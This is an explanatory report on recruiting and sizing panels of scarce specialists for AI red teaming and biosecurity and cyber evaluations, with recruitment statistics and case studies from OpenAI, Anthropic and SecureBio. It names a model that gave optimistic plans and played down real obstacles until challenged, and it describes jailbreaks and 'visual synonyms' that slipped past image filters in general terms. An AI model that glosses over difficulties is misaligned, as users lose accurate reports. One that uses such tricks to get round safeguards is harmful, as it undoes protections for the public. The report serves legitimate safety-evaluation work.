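# Recruiting and retaining scarce specialists for AI red teaming and safety evaluation

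## What specialists do in model testing and why they are hard to engage

AI red teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful capabilities or weak safeguards. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A red teamer asks a model for things it should refuse, tries tricks to get round the refusal (a successful trick is a "jailbreak"), and records what happens. A safety evaluation is a more standardised test of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely, with every model scored the same way. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run both, as do government institutes and independent organisations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of outside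 tests as providing additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Much of this work needs no special training. Almost anyone can recognize an insult from a chatbot, for example. But evaluators need a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus would work, or whether a piece of attack code is a real threat or only looks like one. A specialist here means someone with rare, hard-to-acquire knowledge of a field such as virology or software exploitation.

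### Five jobs

Before any testing, specialists help define threat scenarios: who might misuse the model, for what, and what help they would need from it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early project on biological weapons that began this way. Domain experts with decades of experience worked with Anthropic's staff to determine which information is dangerous, how pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, to matter. Causing harm often takes a long string of correct steps, so one alarming answer is weak evidence of danger.

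Specialists also write test questions, or supply the raw material for them. Anthropic wanted to turn its experts' knowledge into automated evaluations that it could rerun on later models. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a question set of this sort. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Staff took prompts that red teamers had written and had the language model GPT-4 produce many more like them, a method by which a few hours of human work can yield many tests. They then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests.

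Attacking the model is the job most people picture. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a secure interface without the monitoring tools used on the public product. The experts had to learn how to talk to the model and jailbreak it, which suggests that knowing biology and knowing how to break a chatbot are separate skills. Anthropic estimated that subject experts and language-model experts together need 100 hours or more in a domain to find out what a model can do. Sometimes one team already has both kinds of expertise. A group at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents got early access from OpenAI to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and red-teamed it.

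Somebody then has to judge the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of subject experts did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They devised their own biological scenarios from start to finish, ran them on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI calls this expert probing and keeps the term "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards, though its white paper a year earlier used the term more broadly. Experts' judgements can differ. When Anthropic consulted biodefence experts about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, their red-teaming conclusions were mixed, so one expert's opinion would have been a poor guide.

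Finally, specialists provide a human baseline by taking the same test as the model, so that its score can be compared with theirs. The same Claude model approached the human baseline on a set of biology tasks called LabBench and exceeded it on some of them. Any such comparison depends on who took the test and how hard they tried.

### OpenAI's account of external red teaming

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Drawing on that experience, Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for outside red teaming. The first is to discover new risks. Red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that converses in speech, would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Testers of the DALL-E systems found that "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the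 filters against sexual images. The third is to supply domain knowledge that a developer may lack, as when scientists examined how well the o1 models could write experimental protocols. The fourth is to provide independence, because a developer that grades its own product has a conflict of interest. OpenAI chose these successes itself, but they do show that the purposes call for different people, since an observant amateur might have noticed the voice imitation, while evaluating the protocols required a scientist.

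The choice of people, the "cohort", therefore changes with each model. OpenAI's staff, who know the model first, set the initial priorities by looking at where its abilities have probably grown, where earlier models ran into trouble with content policy, and how people are likely to use it. Ideally, each area of testing starts with a question about what the risk is, who might be harmed and who would pose it. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were misleading images and bias in the pictures. OpenAI chooses people by education, age, gender, location and languages spoken, as well as by profession. The outside testers' findings can then change the priorities. An evaluator who recruited well for the last model may still lack the right contacts for the next one.

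Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this form of red teaming. It takes a lot of money and staff time, so smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale, and its findings become outdated as models change. It can harm participants, who must think like adversaries and read unpleasant material. It also creates information hazards, since a newly found jailbreak is useful to people who want to misuse the model. Early access can give red teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and the people best qualified to test a model often have such interests.

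The most serious limit on recruitment is the rising level of knowledge needed to judge a model's answers. As those answers grow more sophisticated, fewer people can tell a correct dangerous answer from a wrong one, so the pool of qualified judges shrinks even if nobody retires.

### How often evaluators use specialists

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. Only 38 relied on people. The other 190 were automated, usually with one language model attacking another.

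The review sorts 15 of the 38 exercises by the participants' expertise. Nine used domain experts, four used expert red teamers (one exercise used both), two used crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and one drew on the general public. Domain experts therefore appear in 60% of the exercises with a listed type of participant. The other 23 exercises have no such label, so the true share across all 38 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. Specialists are probably common in published human red teaming, and published studies often seem vague about who did the work. The label "domain expert" is also loose, since some exercises required specialised degrees and others only experience in a relevant field.

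Seven of the nine exercises with domain experts had fewer than 100 red teamers, and the review lists no size for the other two. In groups that small, a few refusals can change who takes part.

Automation reduces the workload, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it to reserve human time for the most valuable work. It is less clear that automation replaces specialist knowledge. Feffer and colleagues found that attacking agents are commonly instructed to act as an "expert", with little detail about what the expertise consists of. In their simulations, with 22,500 automated attacks, the wording of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. Someone still has to decide what to test for, and in virology that person should know the field.

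### Four constraints on supply

Specialists are scarce for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a higher fee can persuade a busy specialist, but it won't help recruit one whose employer forbids the work.

Few people are qualified for this work. For biology, an official count comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered institutions had approval to access these agents. This count probably overstates the number of people who could judge a hard virology answer, because it covers bacteria and toxins as well as viruses, and approval depends on an FBI records check rather than a test of skill. But it also leaves out everyone abroad and virologists who work only on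 unlisted viruses.

Security is a far larger field, but some of its skills are rare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 192,900 jobs for information security analysts in the United States in 2025. A much smaller group can find a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and write code that exploits it. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the market for such exploits, reports an estimate of thousands of people worldwide, with numbers in the "low hundreds" who could be trained to do it well. The estimate rests on three anonymous interviewees and predates the AI models of 2026, which may have changed what the work demands, so I would treat it as an order of magnitude. Firms also told DeSombre Bernsen that graduates need a year or more of further training before they can produce anything saleable, so new supply comes slowly.

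Exploit developers' time is valuable. An exploit against a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market may sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the price may be $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reaches a customer. Middlemen take much of the difference, and some months of work yield nothing. Even so, an evaluator who bases fees on a security analyst's median pay, about $62 an hour, will attract different people. Income in this market is "feast-or-famine", with long gaps between sales, so steady paid testing might appeal to someone in a gap. Virologists are more likely to be occupied by grants or laboratory work than by selling to buyers, and higher fees may do less to win their time.

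Employers or the law can prevent willing specialists from taking part. The 8,902 approved people average about 39 per institution, so one institution's rule against outside work could remove dozens of candidates at once. Many exploit specialists work for defence contractors, where their jobs require secrecy. Developers also set conditions, such as the non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI asks outside assessors to sign, and can block willing testers by not answering their requests. Feffer and colleagues emailed key companies for permission to attack their models, received no replies, and did not go ahead because doing so would have broken the terms of service.

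Of the constraints on recruitment, reluctance about the work or the company has the least direct evidence. Some people will not want to spend their evenings thinking about how to poison people. Others may not want to help, or appear to help, an AI developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors but reports that some decline payment, depending on their organisation's philosophy. Security researchers also have reason to be wary of strangers who ask about their offensive skills. North Korean hackers have targeted them since 2022 to steal their tools, and foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences under false pretences.

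### Four terms, with one example

These constraints show up in an evaluator's records as people who never reply, who start and do not finish, or who do not come back. Suppose an evaluator wants a human baseline for a virology test and invites 50 virologists. (The numbers are invented.)

Twenty of them agree. The response rate, the share of people invited who agree or reply, is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

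Fifteen of the twenty people enrolled finish the test, so the completion rate, the share of enrolled people who finish, is 75%. The evaluator now has results from 30% of the fifty people it set out to measure.

Six months later a new model arrives, and the evaluator asks the fifteen members to sit the test again. Twelve do. This loss of members between rounds is called attrition, and here it is 20% (three of fifteen).

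Selection bias is an error that arises because the people who took part differ from those who did not. If the fifteen finishers averaged 50% on the test and the other 35 virologists would have averaged 30%, the average for all 50 would have been 36%, so the published baseline is 14 points too high. A model that scores 45% would look worse than the experts, even though it did better than the average of the group the evaluator meant to measure. Attrition can make the error larger. If three of the fifteen, each of whom would have scored 38%, had dropped out, the remaining twelve would have averaged 53%, raising the baseline by another three points. The bias can also run the other way. If the ablest virologists are also the busiest and decline to take part, the baseline comes out too low and the model looks better than it is.

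## Deciding which specialists are needed and how many

Before recruiting anyone, an evaluator should ask whether the job needs a specialist. On some tests, AI models now outscore almost every specialist who has taken them, so paying another virologist to take one of these tests would add little. The best-documented example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the research group Epoch AI lists among the three most common public benchmarks for biological risk.

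### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test measures practical troubleshooting: each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how virologists wrote the questions. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and on average had just under six. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing who the other was. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed any that these non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

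Nobody is expert in all of virology, so for the human baseline SecureBio asked each virologist to name their areas of expertise and gave them questions to match. Nobody received questions they had helped write or review, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The virologists could also use the internet.

The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the results came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison, using only the questions each virologist had answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. SecureBio later worked out that a model had first beaten the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before anyone had a baseline to show it.

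A score of 22.1% looks low for people working in their own fields. Each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individuals were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while the models were surprisingly good at it. The test therefore measures agreement with a small group of experts, which is related to success in the lab but not the same. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and deciding which is right will take a very good virologist.

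Newer models have since scored well above o3. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and, like Gemini 3.1 Pro before it, beat every virologist who had taken the test. Later that year Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The one-point difference means little, because Anthropic's update to its version of the test had raised Mythos 5's score by three points and lowered another model's by four. Anthropic still counts any score of 22.1% or more as notable, but every leading model now reaches that threshold, so it no longer helps distinguish new models from old ones.

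### Which jobs remain

Specialists define threats, write questions, attack the model, judge its answers and provide a baseline. The VCT result removes only part of the last job. An evaluator testing a leading model has no reason to collect another baseline on the VCT, but a new test needs its own, probably from rarer specialists. SecureBio's World Class Bio, for instance, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the specialists who took that test.

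The test questions worth writing are also changing. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a shift at SecureBio from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm. A similar shift makes sense in security testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time on a set of short challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, but averaged 59% on long scenarios. Writing more short challenges is therefore now a poor use of an exploit developer's rare skill.

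Specialists are most needed when nobody has an answer key. Anthropic's red teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and played down real obstacles until they challenged it. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A high VCT score does not help a reader who cannot spot such mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, concludes that similar weaknesses limit that model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* likewise found that human input remained necessary on risky biology tasks, though the model gave experts real help.

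Anthropic asked chemistry experts how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapon. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Experts had also disagreed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Specialists may be easier to replace when the task is developing plans and scenarios. In another exercise with Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathology specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to be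 conclusive, and a later exercise favoured specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, wrote the highest-rated report. A sensible approach is to have generalists draft the scenarios with a good model and reserve the specialists' time for checking them.

Some red-teaming work needs non-specialists, who are also much easier to find. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in a letter to NIST, the US standards agency, advised choosing red teamers with a wide range of skill levels, because a novice and a trained scientist can get different things out of the same model. A panel of only virologists cannot show what a novice would manage.

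### How many testers it takes to find a flaw

Red teaming is a search, so the number of testers depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose that one tester, working for the planned number of hours, has a probability p of finding a given flaw. The chance of missing it is 1 − p. If n testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one finds it is

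P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each tester independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, ten testers together have a 65% chance of finding it and 22 have about a 90% chance. Reaching 90% takes 45 testers if each has a 5% chance and 230 if each has a 1% chance. Returns diminish quickly. In the 10% case, the first tester adds ten percentage points and the twenty-second adds about one.

The 90% is the chance of finding any given flaw. If a model has twenty flaws of this difficulty, 22 testers will find 18 of them on average, but their chance of finding all twenty is about 13%.

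A small pilot can give a rough estimate of p. Suppose two testers work separately, and one finds ten flaws while the other finds eight, including four that the first also found. That is four of the first tester's ten, which suggests a p of about 0.4 for the second tester and a total of about 20 flaws (8 ÷ 0.4). Together they have found 14, so about six remain.

Giving each tester more time raises p. If doubling the hours raised p from 0.05 to 0.10, the evaluator would need 22 people instead of 45, which is useful when candidates are harder to find than money for extra hours. The three PhD biologists who examined GPT-5.5 for SecureBio spent about 22 hours on it in total, well short of Anthropic's early estimate of 100 hours or more per domain. They did not focus on jailbreaks, and SecureBio remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

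The formula's weakest assumption is that testers are independent. People who trained in the same laboratory have learned many of the same methods and may share the same blind spots, so if one of them misses a flaw, the others probably will too. Imagine a flaw that only makes sense to someone who knows a certain technique, which one laboratory in five teaches. Testers from those laboratories have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and everyone else has none. The average p is still 0.10, but the result now depends heavily on where the testers come from:

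- Twenty testers from twenty different laboratories have an 88% chance of finding it.
- Twenty testers from four laboratories, five from each, have a 58% chance, about the same as eight independent testers.
- Twenty testers from one laboratory have a 20% chance, about the same as two independent testers.

An evaluator who already has five people from one good laboratory should usually prefer a competent person from elsewhere to a sixth from the same laboratory. Testers should also work alone at first, because a jailbreak shared early can lead everyone to search in the same place.

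### How many specialists a baseline needs

A baseline is usually an average of specialists' scores, and it is less precise when those scores vary more. If s is the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of spread), the average of n randomly sampled specialists typically differs from the whole group's average by about s/√n, which is called the standard error. The table uses an invented value of 15 percentage points for s.

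| Specialists | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) | Smallest gap usually detected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | ±10.7 | 15 |
| 24 | 3.1 | ±6.3 | 9 |
| 60 | 1.9 | ±3.9 | 5.5 |

The last column gives the true difference between a model and the specialists' average that a standard statistical test would detect four times in five, treating the model's score as exact. Ten specialists would have been more than enough to detect a gap as large as the 22 or so points between o3 and the virologists, but too few to reliably detect a six-point lead for the model. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, so an evaluator should decide what size of gap would change a decision before deciding how many people to recruit. A larger sample does not reduce bias from who agrees to take part.

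The number of questions each specialist answers matters as well as the number of specialists. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

*TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, shows the cost of a good baseline and the limits of adding people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for its eight tasks, at least two per task, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field before starting. An attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing, so the 24 attempts cost about $219,000.

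Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt on each task as the baseline, not the average, so the baseline rises as more people take part. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the better of two experts will on average score about 8 points above the mean, and the best of three about 13. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. More experts on the same tasks would barely narrow it. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many tasks, or 32, and at least 64 experts at two per task. At the same price, their attempts would cost about $584,000.

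Other recent baselines and panels vary widely in size. On an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. Evaluators who keep a task the same can build up a baseline gradually, though few can wait eight years. Anthropic's more recent planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios.

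*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. This option is useful in a very small specialty, where a baseline of four people might mislead more than it informs.

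*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently. The problem extends beyond biology. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Without knowing the time limit, a reader cannot tell whether a low human score reflects the limits of expertise or too little time.

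### Working the recruitment funnel backwards

An evaluator that wants 20 finished baselines has to start with many more than 20 candidates, because some are lost at each step of the recruitment funnel, from identification to finished work. Suppose the evaluator can reach 80% of the people it identifies, 25% of those are interested, 70% of the interested are qualified, 60% of the qualified get through clearance and contracting, and 75% of those finish. (These rates are invented, and an evaluator should replace them with its own once it has them.) The share of identified candidates who finish is then 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.063, or 6.3%. To find how many people each stage needs, the evaluator can divide 20 by each rate in turn, working back from the last step to the first.

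| Stage | People needed | If this stage's rate rose by 10 points, candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 20 | 281 |
| Cleared and contracted | 27 | 273 |
| Qualified | 45 | 278 |
| Interested | 64 | 227 |
| Reached | 254 | 283 |
| Identified | 318 | – |

Interest is the step most worth improving. Because the rates multiply, a gain of ten percentage points helps most where the rate is lowest. Raising a rate from 25% to 35% increases the yield by two-fifths, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. Money and the wording of the invitation may both affect interest, and randomised trials have measured the effect of money.

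However, losing a candidate late wastes more effort than losing one early. Someone who never replies has taken up only one email, while someone who drops out halfway has used up a qualification check, a contract and perhaps a security review. The evaluator also needs about 16 new names to replace one person who would have finished. Quick checks should therefore come early. If an employer's rules will exclude a candidate, the evaluator should find that out in the first conversation, before spending an hour testing the person's knowledge.

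The figure of 318 is also an average, so the evaluator would fall short of 20 finishers nearly half the time by chance alone. To have a 90% chance of getting at least 20, it would need to start with about 410 candidates.

A small specialty may not have that many people. AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists from top programmes at "a few hundred", and a narrower field could easily have only 200 people in the world. At the same rates, approaching all 200 would be expected to produce 12 or 13 finishers, with less than a 5% chance of reaching 20. Even if everyone on the list were qualified, the expected number would be only 18. If the list were no more accurate than before, the share of people who are interested would have to rise from 25% to 40% for the expected number to reach 20.

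With 12 finishers and the spread assumed earlier, the baseline's margin of error is about ±9.5 points, which is small enough to detect a large gap. But the same people are needed to write and review questions, and anyone who does either cannot later serve as a fair baseline for those questions. An evaluator in this position could recruit its baseline group from the wider field, describe it as such, and keep the dozen true specialists for writing the questions and judging the answers.

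## Finding specialists, contacting them and checking their expertise

Once an evaluator knows which specialists it needs, it has six main ways to look for them. Each reaches different people, so the choice affects whose judgement the results reflect.

| Channel | Reaches | Tends to miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | People already interested in AI safety, including some the evaluator has never heard of | Busy people with no reason to look | Weeks to months |
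| Personal referral | People whose skills a colleague has seen | Anyone outside the referrers' circle | Days |
| Professional meeting | Active members of a field, including those who ignore email | People who do not travel | Hundreds in a few days, but only when a meeting is due |
| Membership list or directory | Most of a profession | People with outdated addresses; it may not identify narrow specialties | A month or more, with reminders |
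| Contractor or expert marketplace | People who already sell their time | Those who do not | Days to weeks |
| Bounty platform | Security researchers and jailbreakers | Most virologists, and anyone who wants pay for hours worked | Two to three weeks for a vetted programme |

The speeds for referrals and contractors are rough estimates. The others rest on published cases.

The speed of an open call depends mostly on how long the organiser takes to read applications. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives a closing date of 3 May 2026 and a decision deadline of 25 July, nearly 12 weeks later. That call was for researchers, not red teamers. OpenAI allowed only 12 days between opening applications and starting tests for a July 2025 bounty on biological jailbreaks, and 22 days for the GPT-5 round that followed. It could move quickly partly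 because it also invited people from its list of trusted biology red teamers.

Evaluators that want virologists will have to approach them directly, because biologists are unlikely to come across this work on bounty platforms. Anthropic runs its ordinary security bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, but excludes jailbreaks and directs anyone who has found one to a separate email address. OpenAI also excludes general jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and invites researchers to apply to separate programmes when these arise.

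Hiring a specialist organisation avoids most of the search. SecureBio had its own scientists examine GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, using a version without the usual safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help attack OpenAI's own systems rather than a model. The client should still ask who will do the work, because a firm may have earned its reputation through staff who are busy elsewhere. If every developer hires the same two or three firms, the same few people will test every model. An expert marketplace offers a wider choice, but its profiles often begin as self-descriptions, so the evaluator should check them like any other application.

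### Meeting people or emailing them

Medical research has a more detailed record of what happens when the recruitment channel changes. *Using incentives to recruit physicians into behavioral trials* (Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, 2017) describes the recruitment of 989 American physicians for four studies of decisions about injured patients. The second study had three separate groups.

| How they recruited | Reward | Enrolled | Completion rate |
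|---|---|---|---|
| Conference booth, study 1 | $100 card, activated after the task | 280 | 62% |
| Email to people from study 1 | $100 card after the task | about 50 | 64% |
| Email to personal contacts and people they suggested | $100 card after the task | about 32 | 88% |
| Email to one hospital system's staff | $100 card after the task | about 50 | 56% |
| Conference booth, study 3 | $100 card, activated after the task | 209 | 68% |
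| Conference booth, study 4 | iPad mini worth about $260, handed over at enrolment | 368 | 80% |

Of the physicians emailed by researchers they had never met and promised $100, 56% finished the task, compared with 80% of those who met the researchers and received an iPad. These figures don't show whether the meeting or the iPad made the difference, because the second group also got a reward worth more than twice as much, received it before starting, and had a different task, which took at least two hours instead of one. They were also different physicians, recruited in a different year. Any of these changes, or several together, could have produced the 24-point gap, and some may have narrowed it. Mohan and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. That would have required assigning physicians at random, for example by giving half the people at one booth an iPad and the other half a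 gift card of equal value.

Physicians at the two earlier conferences got a $100 card that worked only after they had finished, and their completion rates were only 6 and 12 percentage points higher than among strangers contacted by email. The highest rate came from emailing trauma surgeons who knew the researchers or knew someone who did. That group was small, and the 28 completions from about 32 surgeons are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Still, weak results from cold email may be due more to the recipients' lack of connection to the researchers than to the use of email.

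These rates appear to count only physicians who had enrolled, leaving out people who deleted the email or walked past the booth. In a scarce specialty, recruiters probably lose more people before enrollment than after it. Even the "strangers" worked for a hospital system in the researchers' own city, so an unknown evaluator writing to a virologist abroad should expect a less favorable response.

The recruitment channel may also have affected who took part. Hospital staff who finished after an email had an average of 16 years of experience, compared with 8.4 for those who finished the iPad study. An evaluator that wants senior specialists could fill its quota quickly at a conference but end up with people who are too junior.

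The booths recruited faster than any other method in the record, enrolling between 15 and 39 physicians an hour. In the iPad study, physicians began posting about it on social media after about four hours, and enrolment rose to 61 an hour. Queues reached 50 or 60 people, and at one point the organisers had the researchers stop because the crowd broke fire-safety rules. Physicians who turned out to be ineligible were angry and called it unfair.

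AI evaluators probably won't draw queues like that. Emergency medicine is a large field, and its members could enrol on the spot for an online task. A virologist may first need an employer's permission and a signed contract, so recruiters can start the process at a meeting but seldom finish it there. Meetings may still be a good place to find security researchers, who have reason to distrust private approaches and can check the organisation named on a booth.

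### Getting an invitation read

Many evaluators will start with a list of names and have to choose between email and post. *A randomised controlled trial of email versus mailed invitation letter* (Harrap, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a long-running national survey of Australian doctors, with more than 18,000 doctors randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone got the same posted invitation and the same first reminder. Doctors who had still not answered then got a second reminder, either a letter with a paper questionnaire or an email with a link, depending on their group. A third reminder went to both groups by post.

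The response rate was 37.59% with letters only and 35.92% with the one email, a difference of 1.66 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 3.06). Some doctors in the email group had no valid email address on file and got a letter instead, which reduced the measured difference. Among doctors with an email address, the difference was 2.63 points.

This is a much better test than a comparison of separate studies, because the doctors were randomly assigned to their reminders. But Harrap and colleagues did not test email as a first approach, and about 73% of the doctors had completed the survey in some earlier year. The emailed doctors also lost the option of answering on paper, so the type of reminder and the way of replying changed together. The gap was clear among general practitioners (2.76 points) but not among other specialists (0.47 points, with an interval from 2.53 points in favour of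 letters to 1.60 in favour of email).

For a national survey, saving on postage may justify losing a percentage point or two in response rate. An evaluator with 200 names would save too little to justify that loss. It can email everyone first and send a letter to anyone who does not reply, at a cost of a few hundred dollars.

Senior people often have an assistant who decides what they see. In *The effect of a monetary incentive for administrative assistants*, Agarwal, Raad and colleagues (2016) tested whether a small gift to the assistant would bring more replies. They posted a short survey to the heads of 152 academic departments of medicine in the United States, and put a $5 coffee-shop card in a randomly chosen half of the envelopes to thank the assistant. Replies came from 45 of the 76 departments that were sent a card (59%) and 33 of the 76 that were not (43%). Agarwal and colleagues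 give the second figure as 46%, so they report a gap of 13 points instead of 16, but their ratio of the two rates, 1.36, matches the raw counts. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.87 (p = 0.055), so the card probably helped but may have had no effect.

The trial's letter to both groups invited the department head to have an assistant or a colleague fill in the form, and nobody recorded who did. The card may have persuaded assistants to pass the letter on, or to answer it themselves. This flaw mattered little for a survey about how departments measure productivity, but a substitute would ruin a virology baseline. I would still write to the assistant, without offering to accept a substitute. Some public laboratories also restrict gifts to staff, so a polite phone call may be safer than a card.

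Agarwal and colleagues received 39 replies after their first mailing, 32 after the second and seven after a phone call, so half came after follow-up. Some of the later replies might have arrived anyway, but an evaluator that writes only once will probably miss replies from a good part of its list.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI publicly invited outside experts to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a group it could consult repeatedly instead of searching for new experts before each release. It listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology and law. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and an interest in AI safety, and could not have conflicts of interest, but they did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people from many countries and backgrounds, and for fluency in more than one language.

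OpenAI paid members for the projects they joined, did not expect them to test every model, and said that as little as five hours a year would be useful. These terms make it easier for someone who runs a laboratory to take part, but five hours allows only shallow testing. If a domain needs 100 hours of expert attention, as Anthropic once estimated, an evaluator would need 20 members who each gave five hours that year.

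Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI hoped to reply to all applicants by the end of that month and said it might reopen the call. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that the company was still using the network in April 2025. As an example of its red teaming, OpenAI cites the work on GPT-4o, which involved more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages.

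OpenAI's more recent public invitations to biology specialists have been narrower. After two bounty rounds in 2025, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened in April 2026 with rolling admissions, and people who missed the first cohort were still considered for later ones. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and continuing, covering each new frontier model. Rolling admission suits scarce specialists because a virologist who is busy in April may be free in September.

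For broader reviews, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside organisations to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a model's risks adequately. It expects several assessors to divide each case according to their expertise. Part of the recruiting therefore falls to the assessors, who will be looking for many of the same people.

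### Anthropic's application screening

In 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty programme to recruit testers for a new safeguard against jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, all but six of them through the application form. About 183 became active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

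51% of applicants received an invitation, and 45% of those invited did a meaningful amount of testing. At those rates, an evaluator would need about 87 applications and 44 invitations for every 20 active testers. The loss after the invitation is striking because these volunteers had already filled in a form. It may be partly because accepting required nothing of them and the programme paid mainly for successful jailbreaks.

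The form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the people with the highest scores. They included university professors, contractors who red-team language models, and newcomers. Most said they had jailbroken models before, but they classified their own experience, choosing between "new", "part-time" or hobbyist, and full-time bounty hunter.

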